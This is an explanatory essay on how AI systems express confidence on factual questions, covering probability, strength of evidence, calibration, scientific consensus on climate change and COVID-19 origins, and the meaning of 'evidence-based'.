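# How AI systems should express confidence and evidence on factual questions

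## Probability, strength of evidence and expert agreement

An AI system's answer to a factual question, for example about a medicine or a climate projection, often includes phrases such as "studies show", "experts agree", "likely" or "there is no evidence". These phrases indicate how far the reader should rely on the claim beside them. Doctors, scientists and journalists used them loosely long before chatbots existed, and large language models, the programs that generate chatbots' text, learned them from human writing.

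Suppose someone asks whether magnesium tablets prevent migraines. Here are four possible answers, invented for the purpose (nothing below depends on whether magnesium works):

- "Experts agree that magnesium prevents migraines."
- "Taking magnesium for migraines is evidence-based."
- "Magnesium probably prevents migraines."
- "Magnesium prevents migraines."

"Experts agree", "evidence-based", "probably" and a plain assertion make different claims about the tablets, though a reader in a hurry may take the same message from all four. "Experts agree" is a claim about people, and a survey of neurologists could confirm or refute it without anyone examining a patient. "Evidence-based" means that studies have been done and the results favour the tablets, but it doesn't specify how many studies there were or how good they were. "Probably" puts the probability above one half and gives no reason. A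 plain assertion commits the speaker to the claim without indicating how certain or well supported it is, so the reader has to guess whether the matter is settled or the speaker left the doubt out.

Any of these answers can be right while another is wrong. Before the first trial, a biochemist who understands the mechanism well might be justified in saying "probably", but "evidence-based" would be hard to justify. After one small favourable trial, "evidence-based" becomes defensible, even if most neurologists remain unconvinced.

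Four quantities lie behind the wording.

| Quantity | Meaning | Made-up value for magnesium |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the claim | How likely the claim is to be true, given everything the speaker knows | 70% |
| Strength of evidence | How much evidence there is and how good it is, and so how far a new study could be expected to move the probability | Two small trials |
| Expert agreement | The share of researchers qualified to judge the claim who accept it | Eight in ten |
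| Effect size | How much difference the treatment (or other cause) makes | One migraine day fewer a month |

Effect size is the easiest to distinguish from the other measures. If a trial of 50,000 people showed that a remedy shortens a seven-day cold by two hours, and no specialist disputed the result, the evidence would be strong and the probability that the remedy works would be close to 1, but few people would bother to buy it. Agreement and probability are also easy to distinguish. If each of a hundred specialists thinks a claim is 70% likely, all hundred may answer "yes" when a survey asks whether they accept it. Agreement is then complete, even though none of them puts the probability above 70%.

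A probability depends on what the speaker knows, so two careful speakers can give different probabilities for the same claim. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that every probability comes from a method of prediction, which includes a choice about what to consider and what to ignore. One example is the 87% risk of breast cancer that doctors gave the actress Angelina Jolie. They presumably grouped her with women who had a particular genetic mutation and looked up how often such women develop the disease. Doctors who grouped patients differently could have reached another figure.

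### The same probability on different evidence

A fair coin has a probability of one half of landing heads. A new, untested drug might also have a probability of about one half of working, if nothing chemists know about it points either way. Decades of tosses support the coin's probability, but there is almost no evidence for the drug's.

The difference shows when new evidence arrives. If a coin's bias is unknown and every possible bias seems equally plausible, the probability of heads starts at 1/2, and a single toss that lands heads raises it to 2/3. If such a coin has already landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses, the probability is also 1/2, but one more head raises it only to 52/103, or about 0.505. For the drug, suppose the probability that it works is 50%, and a trial would come out positive 80% of the time if it works and 10% of the time if it does not. A positive result would raise the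 probability to 89%, and a negative one would lower it to 18%. A speaker who said "50%" the day before the trial would have been correct, but a listener would also have wanted to know how easily that figure could change.

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the classic account of strength of evidence, which he called "weight", in *The Weight of Arguments* (1921). In his account, probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence. A new finding can raise or lower an argument's probability, but "it will always increase its 'weight'". Keynes denied that an argument with more weight is "more likely to be right". For example, someone who knows that an urn holds equal numbers of black and white balls has more evidence than someone who has no idea of the proportions, but both put the chance of drawing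 white at one half, and neither has made an error.

As Peden (2018) points out, lawyers typically use "weight of evidence" for the balance of the evidence for or against guilt, which is close to the opposite of what Keynes meant. "Strength of evidence", as defined above, is also slightly broader than Keynes's weight because it includes quality. Twenty badly run trials may be weaker evidence than one good one. More evidence also doesn't always make a probability more stable. When a large, careful trial contradicts a dozen small ones, the total amount of evidence has grown, but the question may be less settled than before.

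A probability of one half can therefore come from knowing that a coin is fair, from having hardly any evidence, or from having plenty that conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) describes attempts to capture such differences by replacing the single number with a range. The fair coin gets exactly 0.5, and the coin of unknown bias gets everything from 0 to 1. A wide range can reflect conflicting evidence as well as missing evidence. If two equally reliable witnesses testify, one that the coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails, there is more evidence than before but the range stays wide. Defenders of single numbers answer that the weight of evidence already shows in how much a probability would shift on new evidence, as it did with the two coins. Philosophers have not settled which representation is best. On either view, stating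 only "50%" omits information about the evidence behind it.

Keynes was unsure whether the amount of evidence behind a probability matters much in practice, but many people act as if it does. In a problem devised by Daniel Ellsberg, an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportion. Many subjects would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "not red" than on "not blue". No single assignment of probabilities makes both choices best for someone who only wants to maximise expected winnings. A dislike of betting on unknown odds would explain the pattern, although some experiments find it less common than its fame suggests.

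Keynes gave a plainer reason to distinguish probability from strength of evidence: when little is known but more could be learned, the best course is often to gather more evidence. A patient considering the untested drug may do well to wait for a trial, whereas someone betting on a fair coin gains nothing by waiting. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for machine learning. Uncertainty about a fair coin is "aleatoric", meaning that no further data would improve on 50%, while "epistemic" uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge and shrinks as data come in. Some institutions already report probability and strength of evidence separately. The United Nations' climate panel has one scale for likelihood and another for confidence, and medicine has GRADE, a system for rating the certainty of evidence.

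### Calibration

A probability attached to one claim is hard to mark right or wrong. If a system gives a claim 60% and the claim turns out false, the system may still have judged well. Over many claims a test becomes possible. Höltgen puts it in terms of counts: of 100 events given a probability of 0.6, about 60 should occur. A speaker who passes this test at every level of confidence is *calibrated*, which as a formula is

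P(true | stated confidence p) = p

This means that a fraction p of the claims to which the speaker gives confidence p are true. Here is an example with 20 claims.

| Stated confidence | Claims | True | Share true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 7 | 70% | 20 points |
| 60% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 0 points |
| 20% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 40 points |

This speaker is overconfident at the top of the scale and underconfident at the bottom. The usual summary of miscalibration is the *expected calibration error*. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) computes it by averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighting each gap by its share of the claims. Here, half of the claims have a gap of 0.20, a quarter have none and a quarter have a gap of 0.40, so the error is 0.10 + 0 + 0.10 = 0.20.

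Whether the speaker counts as calibrated depends on how the claims are grouped. The stated probabilities in the table add up to 9 + 3 + 1 = 13 expected true claims, which is exactly how many there were. Höltgen counts a set of predictions as calibrated whenever these totals match, so the speaker meets that broad definition for the 20 claims taken together. But a reader who relied on the answers marked 90% would still have been wrong three times in ten. The common definition and the formula above therefore require a match at each level of probability.

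Twenty claims are also far too few to judge by, since three out of five could easily be luck. Höltgen calculates that a forecaster whose probabilities are 0.2 too high on average will look nearly accurate, with an average error under 0.05, in at most about 10% of samples of 200 predictions. With 500 predictions, that limit falls to 0.4%.

A system can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a reader tell true claims from false ones. Suppose it has to judge 100 claims, of which 60 are true, and it answers "60% likely" to every one. Its calibration error is zero, but it only needed to know the proportion of claims that are true. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) illustrates this with two calibrated weather forecasters, one who always gives rain a probability of 0.5 and another who gives only 0 or 1 and is always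 right.

An example of Höltgen's can be used to calculate how much worse off people are with an uninformative forecast. Carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes 1 unit of annoyance, and being caught in the rain without one causes 3. If the probability of rain is p, carrying an umbrella causes 1 − p units on average and leaving it at home causes 3p, so carrying it is better whenever p is above 25%. Suppose 60 of 100 days are wet. A forecaster who says 60% every morning leads people to carry umbrellas every day, which causes 40 units of annoyance over the 40 dry days. A second forecaster says 90% on 60 of the days, 54 of which are wet, and 15% on the other 40, 6 of which are wet. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, but people who follow the second one carry an umbrella needlessly on 6 days and get soaked on 6, for a total of 6 + 18 = 24 units.

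Statisticians call what the second forecaster adds *sharpness*, *refinement* or *resolution*, though the definitions differ somewhat. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) treats accurate forecasting as the joint task of removing systematic mistakes and making forecasts as informative as possible. These aims conflict, because informative forecasts are harder to keep calibrated, and a cautious forecaster can protect a good calibration score by moving forecasts towards the average. For language models, Terranova and colleagues measure the informative part as *discrimination*, the chance that a correct answer receives a higher confidence than an incorrect one. The system that always gives 60% scores no better than chance on that measure. In their tests of 23 open models, further training to follow instructions generally improved discrimination in the models'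 internal confidence but worsened its calibration, so one score cannot substitute for the other.

Neither score measures the strength of evidence. A calibrated system may justifiably assign a probability of 60% both to a claim tested in forty conflicting trials and to a claim based on a hunch.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. In the main phase of training, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its internal numbers, called *parameters*, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Further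 training on example answers and on ratings of its output turns the model into an assistant.

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, and these are not probabilities that a claim is true. "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", an example from Yang and colleagues, state the same fact, but a model divides its probability among these and all other wordings. Yang and colleagues also note that training a model to give the most plausible continuation may not lead it to the most factual one. Token probabilities are closer to the probability that an answer is correct when the format leaves little choice of wording. On multiple-choice questions, Terranova and colleagues found that the probabilities a model gave to the option letters were the best calibrated of the confidence measures they compared. When models of 8 to 12 billion parameters answered in free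 text, the average token probability had a calibration error of 0.537, worse than the 0.490 for the models' own hedging words. They conclude that in free text the average token probability reflects how fluent the wording is.

The probability a language model gives a sentence is even less directly tied to the quality of the studies behind the claim. "Magnesium prevents migraines" might appear in a report of a careful trial, an advertisement and a forum post. Standard training raises the sentence's probability by the same rule each time, without labelling it with the number of patients or the quality of the method. A model can learn about quality indirectly, because people also write about which trials were weak and which journals are careful, but training doesn't ensure that it uses this knowledge when it makes a confident claim. It may write "research shows" because those words often come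 at that point in health articles. Yang and colleagues report earlier findings that models' verbal expressions of confidence seemed to imitate the language of their training text more than they reflected the models' actual uncertainty.

*Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) explored training models to cite the training documents from which they acquired a piece of knowledge. Ordinary models also keep some trace of where an answer came from, at least within a conversation. In *Context or Knowledge*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) gave four models a short document and a simple question, such as the capital of France, then asked whether the answer had come from the document or from the model's own knowledge. Removing the document after the model had answered never changed its reply about the source. The researchers then replaced the internal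 state the model had stored while processing the question and answer with the state from a run that had the same question and answer but a different document. Every reply about the source switched to match the other run. The models had therefore stored and used a record of whether the answer came from the document or from memory, but that record doesn't show whether the document was reliable.

Many current systems search the web before they answer, which gives the model the sources and often their methods. This helps only if the model uses that information when it writes its answer. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models documents about invented agencies, crimes and disasters, written in styles that ranged from an encyclopedia to fan fiction and labelled with matching web addresses. The models could correctly identify which kinds of source were better. Yet when the only relevant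 document was untrustworthy, and the instructions told them to ignore such sources, every model tested repeated its contents more than 35% of the time. Models that reasoned at length before answering did better. Because the models dated from 2025 and earlier, little can be inferred from their failure rates about the best systems of late 2026. The test does establish that identifying the better source and writing an answer that reflects that judgment are separate abilities.

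A fluent sentence about magnesium may thus rest on a large trial, a common opinion or a familiar turn of phrase, and a reader who has only the wording to go on can't tell which. Phrases such as "scientific consensus", "evidence-based", "no evidence" and "likely" should therefore be examined for which of the four quantities each one conveys and which it leaves unclear.

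## What "scientific consensus" says and leaves out

A reader who sees "There is a scientific consensus that human activity is warming the planet" learns that experts agree, but has to infer how probable the claim is, how strong the evidence is and how large the warming might be. These inferences are often good, but they depend on why the scientists agree, which the sentence leaves out.

A consensus is broad agreement on a claim among the researchers qualified to judge it. Philosophers dispute how broad the agreement must be. Aviezer Tucker reserves the word for unanimous agreement among experts. Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), doubts that any wide agreement in the history of science has been complete. Miller counts the claim that HIV causes AIDS as a consensus, although a few scientists deny it, because doctors base treatment on it and universities teach it as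 fact. On this view, a consensus doesn't require a particular percentage of agreement.

A consensus is more than a majority, so a claim that only 60% of specialists accept does not qualify. It also differs from an organisation's official position, which members may dispute in private. In a 1956 report on atomic radiation, leading American geneticists hid major disagreements among themselves about safe doses. According to John Beatty's history of the episode, which Miller retells, they feared that physicists would claim authority over radiation safety if geneticists looked divided, and they thought the public coped badly with uncertainty.

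A consensus also doesn't always mean that further research is unlikely to change the answer. Researchers can agree too early. They can also agree on only part of a subject. Physicists, for example, share the mathematics of quantum mechanics but disagree about what it implies about reality. Agreement also may not reflect what each researcher privately believes. Miller treats consensus as joint acceptance, meaning that researchers take a claim for granted in their work. In the 18th century, some scientists reasoned with "caloric", a supposed fluid of heat, without being committed to its existence.

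### How researchers measure agreement

Researchers can assess scientific consensus by counting papers, asking experts or convening a panel. The best-known count is Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues' (2013) *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature*. They collected 11,944 abstracts from 1991 to 2011 that matched the topics "global warming" or "global climate change", and sorted them by their position on whether humans are responsible for the warming.

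| Position in the abstract | Share of all abstracts |
|---|---|
| None expressed | 66.4% |
| Humans are causing warming | 32.6% |
| Humans are not causing it | 0.7% |
| Uncertain | 0.3% |

The 97% figure is the share of abstracts endorsing human-caused warming among the third that expressed a position. By the same counts, 33% of all abstracts endorsed human causation and 99.3% did not reject it. Which percentage is most informative depends on why the other abstracts took no position. Researchers writing about coral may leave out the cause of warming because they doubt it, or because they take it for granted, as astronomers rarely mention that the Earth orbits the Sun.

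To check their ratings, Cook and colleagues invited authors to rate their own papers. Fewer of these papers fell into the "no position" group, and 97.2% of those that took a position endorsed human causation. *Skeptical Science Study Finds 97% Consensus on Human-Caused Global Warming* (dana1981 and Cook, 2013) explains that the original raters came from the volunteer team of a website that rebuts climate denial. The match between the two sets of ratings helps address the concern that these raters were biased, but it helps less if the authors who replied were unusually supportive of the consensus.

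Later work also finds a strong consensus. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) puts the published estimates between 97% and 99.9%. Part of that range comes from how papers are counted. In 2021 Mark Lynas and two colleagues examined a random 3,000 of 88,125 climate papers published since 2012 and found four sceptical ones. They concluded that the consensus exceeds 99% of all papers, including those that take no position. The comparable figure from the 2013 data is the 99.3% above, so the rise from 97% is mostly not due to scientists changing their minds.

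Surveys measure scientists' opinions directly, but many scientists don't reply. In *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (2024), Vickers, Adamo and colleagues tried to get more replies with a survey that takes ten seconds. In June 2023 they emailed 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries, nearly always through a colleague at the same institution, and asked whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. About 34% answered, compared with 25% for the leading survey on climate change. Halfway through the survey, 95.2% of respondents agreed. By the end, after a reminder, this had fallen to 93.2%, so only about 89% of the later respondents agreed. Scientists who never replied may have been even less likely to agree.

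A panel such as the United Nations' climate panel reads the evidence and negotiates a joint statement. The statement can therefore include reasons and degrees of certainty, which a headcount can't. Its readers usually don't learn how much the members disagreed before agreeing on the wording. Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, a review of the philosophical debate, describes the philosopher Miriam Solomon as sceptical of such panels. She thinks they help to spread findings and give them public legitimacy, but don't make the conclusions any better supported.

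### Why 97% agreement is not a 97% probability

The share of scientists who agree with a claim can be well below the probability that the claim is true. In the survey by Vickers and colleagues, 7% did not agree that a virus causes COVID-19, but nobody should conclude that there is a 7% chance of some other cause. The researchers suggest that some scientists think nothing in science is ever beyond reasonable doubt, and that others may enjoy being contrary or may have clicked carelessly. One respondent explained that lifestyle and other illnesses were also causes. Ignorance of the subject explains little, since physicists agreed as often as the whole group.

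It can also be well above it, as with the hundred specialists who all accept a claim that each thinks is only 70% likely. The link between the two runs through Bayes' rule:

odds after learning of the agreement = odds before × P(agreement | claim true) / P(agreement | claim false)

How strongly agreement among researchers supports a claim depends on how likely they would be to agree if it were true, compared with how likely they would be to agree if it were false. If they would have agreed just as readily on a false claim, their agreement is no evidence for it, whether 60% or 100% of them accept it. Even 90% agreement is strong evidence if they would almost certainly have noticed an error. A count of papers doesn't measure either probability.

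### The argument from agreement to truth

Most people who cite a consensus as a reason to believe something rely on an argument like this:

1. Nearly all the researchers qualified to judge the claim accept it.
2. Each of them is more likely to accept it if it is true than if it is false.
3. They formed their views at least partly independently.
4. Nothing else explains their agreement as well as shared knowledge does.
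5. So the claim is probably true.

Surveys and paper counts can provide evidence only that researchers agree. The assumption that each researcher is more likely to accept a truth than a falsehood rests on training and track record, and it is more plausible for chemists predicting a reaction than for experts predicting a war. If each member of a group is right more than half the time and they judge independently, then by Condorcet's 18th-century jury theorem, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Miller notes in a review that it is unclear when either condition holds in real cases.

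Independence is hard to define. The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that if a thousand followers blindly repeat a guru's claim, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's word. A second opinion adds evidence only to the extent that its holder would have been less likely to agree if the claim were false. Miller objects that a strict demand for independence would penalise good science. Researchers who criticise one another's work and divide the labour constantly influence each other's views, and they probably do better than the same people working alone.

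Tucker therefore looks at the whole group and asks what best explains its agreement. In *The epistemic significance of consensus*, he argues that consensus is neither necessary nor sufficient for knowledge, but that shared knowledge may be its best explanation once the alternatives have been eliminated. On his account, the agreement must not be coerced, as it was when the Soviet state threatened biologists who rejected Lysenko's theories. The group must also be large, and no part of it should share an interest, ideology or bias that would explain its view. As in a controlled experiment, if the members have nothing else relevant in common, knowledge is left as the cause.

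Solomon and Miller think coincidence is a more plausible explanation of agreement than Tucker allows. Leaders of the world's orthodox religions disagree about the most fundamental doctrines, yet all reject homosexuality, and Miller gives that agreement no weight as evidence. People are subject to so many influences that groups with different biases will sometimes reach the same view. Tucker replies that each bias would then have to make the shared view very likely, which he considers improbable.

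Miller's own account adds a requirement about the evidence. He thinks a consensus probably reflects knowledge to the extent that three conditions hold:

- The researchers mean the same thing by their terms and use the same standards of evidence.
- Several different kinds of evidence appear to support the claim.
- The group is socially diverse, for example in politics and in who pays for the research.

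He illustrates the need for diversity with an imaginary consensus that passive smoking doesn't raise the risk of lung cancer. Studies of populations, animals and cell cultures might all support it, but if tobacco companies had funded them all, there would still be a good chance that the conclusion was false.

Jacob Stegenga, another philosopher, accepts that diversity often helps but denies that it is necessary. He would rely on stricter methods for assessing all the available evidence, and he warns that too much diversity can make assessments less disciplined. The historian Naomi Oreskes puts more weight on judging the theory itself, by its successful predictions and the convergence of different kinds of evidence. The drawback, according to Miller, is that if the quality of the evidence alone justifies belief, a well-supported theory would deserve belief even if most scientists rejected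 it, and consensus would not itself be a reason to believe a theory.

Purely social tests have the opposite weakness. Helen Longino asks whether a community has public venues for criticism, responds to criticism, shares standards and gives every qualified person a hearing. Goldman replied that creationists with their own peer-reviewed journals could pass a lenient version of this test. Miller's mixed account seems the most reasonable of these, but it is hard for outsiders to apply because they need to know something about both the evidence and the people. This includes developers deciding whether an AI system should defer to a consensus.

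### What shared sources do to a hundred experts

To get a rough idea of how much independence matters, suppose 100 experts all accept a claim that started at even odds, and each expert is right 70% of the time, whether the claim is true or false. One expert's "yes" multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. If the experts were fully independent, multiplying by 2.33 a hundred times would give odds of more than 10³⁶ to 1.

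No real group of experts deserves that much trust, because its members read the same papers and learned the same methods. Let the correlation between any two experts' being right be 0.3, where 0 means independence and 1 means that they are always right or wrong together. A standard formula for averages of correlated measurements then gives the number of independent voices that the group is worth:

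100 / (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 3.3

Multiplying even odds by 2.33 about 3.3 times gives roughly 16 to 1, or a probability of 94%. That is good reason to believe the claim, but much weaker evidence than the headcount suggests. Adding another 900 experts with the same correlation would barely change the result, since the number of independent opinions can never exceed 1/0.3, or 3.33. If the original hundred had a correlation of 0.1, they would count as 9.2 independent opinions and move even odds to about 2,400 to 1. This arithmetic gives some support to Tucker's and Miller's preference for a varied group.

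This is a rule of thumb, because the formula describes how much an average varies, and a correlation of 0.3 doesn't determine how often all 100 experts will agree. If everyone repeats the same textbook, which is right 70% of the time, on three questions in ten and judges independently on the rest, any two experts have a correlation of 0.3. But a unanimous answer almost certainly came from the textbook, so it counts as only one expert's answer and moves the odds only to 2.3 to 1. The correlation can also be 0.3 if questions differ in difficulty, so that the share of experts who answer correctly varies smoothly from one question to the next. A unanimous answer then suggests an easy question, and with a common statistical model of that variation (a beta distribution) the odds are about 100 to 1.

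If 100 experts judged a true claim independently, and each had a 70% chance of being right, about 70 of them would usually accept it. All 100 would accept it only about three times in 10¹⁶. So when everyone agrees, either they have drawn on a common source or the evidence is so clear that nearly any competent person would reach the same conclusion. Finding out which requires looking at the evidence.

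### Three claims about consensus

Human-caused warming does well by most of these standards. Abstracts, researchers' ratings of their own papers and surveys all show near-complete agreement, and Oreskes argues that the theory has the marks of good science, including successful predictions and different kinds of evidence that support the same conclusion. Saying there is a scientific consensus is accurate, and the claim that humans are causing warming is probably more than 97% likely to be true. But the 97% figure measures agreement only on that claim, not on how much a given quantity of carbon dioxide will warm the planet or what governments should do about it. When researchers asked people who wrote the United Nations panel's reports a different question, whether climate change is a crisis, agreement was still high, at 88%.

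The origin of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, is harder to summarise. The two main hypotheses are that the virus passed naturally from animals to people and that it escaped in a research-related accident. *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of experts for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. Of the 1,138 experts invited, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, 168 in 47 countries gave usable answers. On average, they gave a natural origin a 77% probability and a research accident 21%. The median for a natural origin was 90%, and a quarter of the respondents put it at 96% or more.

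Four out of five experts in the survey thought a natural origin more likely than not. "Four in five experts favour a natural origin" gives the share of experts who hold a view, while "experts put a natural origin at 77%" gives the average of their probabilities, and the two numbers are only coincidentally similar. Only 12% of the experts thought no further research was needed, and 51% saw major gaps in the evidence.

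The survey had a response rate of 15%, which even Wain-Hobson, in *Specialist Opinion*, an essay for the campaign group Biosafety Now, conceded was apparently not unusual. It also left out countries that the monitoring group Freedom House rates as not free, including China. Medical Brief reported that reactions on social media ranged from "an important global survey" to "fake study". Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reported a similar average from a separate exercise, in which more than 50 "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting world events, put the probability of a natural origin at 74%.

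In January 2025 the CIA leaned the other way. A spokesperson told CBS News that the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and that both remained plausible. "More likely" refers to the probability, while "low confidence" refers to the evidence, which in Fortune's (2025) explanation of the term is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. The CIA's analysts had no new evidence and had re-examined what they already had. A headline saying that the CIA believes in a laboratory leak would omit the warning that the evidence is weak.

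Official bodies also disagree about the origin of COVID-19. The FBI and the Department of Energy have leaned towards a laboratory incident, but the National Intelligence Council and four other American agencies judged a natural origin more likely, according to International Business Times UK's *Tulsi Gabbard Spends Her Final Hours as Spy Chief Accusing Fauci* (2026). In 2025 the Trump administration went further and replaced some government pages about COVID-19 with one that presents a laboratory leak as the true origin, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026).

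An advisory group to the World Health Organization concluded in June 2025 that "the weight of available evidence" suggested COVID spilled over from animals, according to WHO. "Weight" here means the balance of the evidence, not its amount, which was limited. China had not shared the early genetic sequences and laboratory records that WHO requested, and the group couldn't rule out an accident, as CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service, noted. Most of the group's original members repeated the judgment the following year. Venter, Manuguerra and colleagues (2026), in *COVID's origins*, wrote that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin but that certainty must wait for more data. In August 2026 Axios' *We'll probably never know how COVID originated* (2026) still described the question as unresolved.

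"Scientific consensus" would therefore be a poor description of this case, because it leaves out the fifth of experts who gave other origins a probability of at least 50% and the half who saw major gaps. Calling the question only "unresolved" would obscure the fact that most of the experts surveyed clearly favor a natural origin. A chatbot can avoid both mistakes in two sentences, by saying that most virologists and epidemiologists surveyed think a natural origin is more likely and that important data are missing.

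Vickers and colleagues recall that from the 1930s to the 1950s, scientists in the United States, Britain and Australia tended to dismiss continental drift, the idea that continents move, as hopeless, while South African scientists were more open to it. Most geologists came to accept the idea in the 1960s because of evidence from the ocean floor, and schools now teach it as basic geology. An accurate survey of American geologists in 1950 would have misled its readers about whether continents move.

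A survey that included South Africa would have shown that agreement depended on where scientists worked, a sign that it may have partly reflected local scientific culture. Even the local agreement was partly exaggerated. The American geologist Arthur Mirsky later admitted that he had taken a harder line against drift than he really held, to needle its supporters. One reversal doesn't show how often a consensus fails, and such cases are famous partly because they are unusual. Miller remarks that for every Galileo there are hundreds of misguided contrarians whom history has forgotten.

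### What happens when people hear about a consensus

Many people underestimate how much climate scientists agree. In April 2026, 58% of Americans said most scientists think global warming is happening, and 20% said there is a lot of disagreement, according to *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), the National Center for Science Education's summary of a university survey. Campaigners have long hoped that correcting this mistake would also change what people believe about the climate.

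The largest international test is the 27-country experiment, with 10,527 participants. One group read a control message, a second read that 97% of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening, and a third read both this and that 88% agree it is a crisis. Before reading the messages, participants underestimated the 97% figure by an average of 12 percentage points. The gap was largest in China and smallest in Germany.

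The 97% message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations. If answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read it gave a higher estimate than about 68% of the control group. Participants' own beliefs about climate change moved by only 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations, which puts the average reader above 52% to 54% of the control group. Worry rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. Adding the 88% figure made no difference.

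Critics can fairly ask whether such small shifts are worth pursuing, particularly if they don't extend to support for policy. An earlier meta-analysis that included other kinds of message also found no effect on support for action. Defenders reply that the message costs almost nothing and can reach millions of people. The experiment can't show how long the effect lasts in daily life. According to NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026), 48% of Americans say the Earth is warming mostly because of human activity, and the share has barely changed in a decade. That is discouraging for campaigners, although nobody knows what the share would have been without their efforts.

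Another objection is that the message might backfire among people whose politics make them suspicious of climate science. At least one earlier study found such an effect among conservatives, while others found that conservatives responded as much as everyone else, or more. The recent meta-analyses found no difference by ideology. In the 27-country test, the messages worked better on right-leaning participants and on those with less trust in climate scientists, which is good evidence against a general backfire. But the samples were not representative, with 68% of participants holding a university degree and 82% living in cities.

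In *The Language of Doubt Impacts Consensus Judgements*, Hew, Rottman and Horne (2025) asked about a "lack of consensus" and found that a question's wording also affects how people judge agreement. A more basic limitation is that a consensus message gives no reasons. An American in 1950 could have read a true message that most geologists rejected continental drift, and nothing in it would have shown that the geologists were wrong.

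### A search tool that counts papers

Consensus is also the name of an AI search tool for academic papers. For some questions it shows a "Consensus Meter", a coloured bar showing how many of the papers it found answer "yes", "possibly", "mixed" or "no". Jonathan Jarry tested the tool in September 2025 for *AI Comes for Academics. Can We Rely on It?*, an article for the McGill Office for Science and Society. He mostly used the free mode, which summarised the abstracts of up to ten papers. The tool did well in several respects. He found no invented citations, and it recognised a reference to a famous academic hoax.

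The meter was less reliable. When Jarry asked whether ivermectin can treat cancer, the written answer was that there wasn't enough evidence in humans, but the bar leaned heavily towards "yes". He saw similarly skewed bars for craniosacral therapy and for the absorption of fentanyl through the skin. The written summaries also changed when he repeated a question. When he asked three times about acetaminophen in pregnancy, two summaries cited "some studies" that had found no increased risk of low birth weight, and one cited "large studies and systematic reviews" that had found no significant increase. The tool may have improved since then, but better software won't remove the problems that come from counting every paper equally.

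Such a meter counts the handful of papers that a search happened to return, which doesn't measure agreement among qualified researchers. Enthusiasts for a doubtful therapy may write most of the papers about it, while researchers who think it absurd never study it. Jarry notes that much of the criticism of pseudoscience appears in blogs, magazines and podcasts, where a search of journals won't find it. Cook and colleagues also counted papers, but they counted thousands, and did so to learn what scientists accept. To learn whether a treatment works, a reader needs the results weighted by the size and quality of the studies, with results in mice kept separate from results in people.

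Counting studies for and against a claim can give the wrong answer even when every study is honest and well run. Suppose a drug works, but ten trials are so small that each has only a 30% chance of detecting the benefit. On average, three will find a significant benefit and seven will not, so a meter that counts "not significant" as "no" will show about 70% against the drug. Adding a hundred more trials of the same size would leave that figure at about 70%. Pooling the data from the original ten trials, assuming they were alike, would give a better than 99% chance of detecting the benefit.

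Selective publication can make a useless remedy look effective. Suppose researchers run 200 trials of such a remedy and 10 look favourable by luck. If they publish all 10 but only 5 of the other 190, two-thirds of the published papers will support the remedy. Pooling the published results can't correct this, because 185 trials are missing.

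## What "evidence-based" and "no evidence" mean

Counting papers is misleading because it ignores how good each study is. The phrase "evidence-based" comes from a group of doctors who had a related complaint about their own profession. Gordon Guyatt, a physician at McMaster University in Canada, introduced the term "evidence-based medicine" in 1991, and a working group he led set out the programme a year later. The group thought that doctors relied too much on habit, senior colleagues and reasoning from biology, and wanted them to find and judge studies for themselves.

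In 1996 David Sackett, another founder of the movement, and four colleagues defined evidence-based medicine as "the conscientious, explicit, and judicious use of current best evidence" in the care of individual patients. "Best" means the best available, so if nobody has run a trial, the doctor should look for the next best evidence. The doctor's skill and the patient's wishes count as well. In this original use, "evidence-based" describes how someone reaches a decision. Two doctors can read the same poor trials of a remedy and both practise evidence-based medicine, even if one advises against the remedy and the other suggests it because it is cheap and harmless.

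By the end of the decade British ministers were promising evidence-based policy, and teachers, police forces and sellers of supplements later took up the phrase. People began to apply it to treatments and claims as well as decisions. It can now cover very different levels of evidence. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, an American education law, applies the term to four tiers of programme. The top tier requires a favourable result from a well-designed experiment, while the bottom tier accepts a programme with a rationale drawn from research, as long as someone is still studying its effects.

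| Use of "evidence-based" | What the speaker claims | What would make the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| A method of deciding | The decision drew on the best studies available | Nobody looked for studies, or they ignored what they found |
| Some evidence exists | At least one study favours the claim | There is no favourable study |
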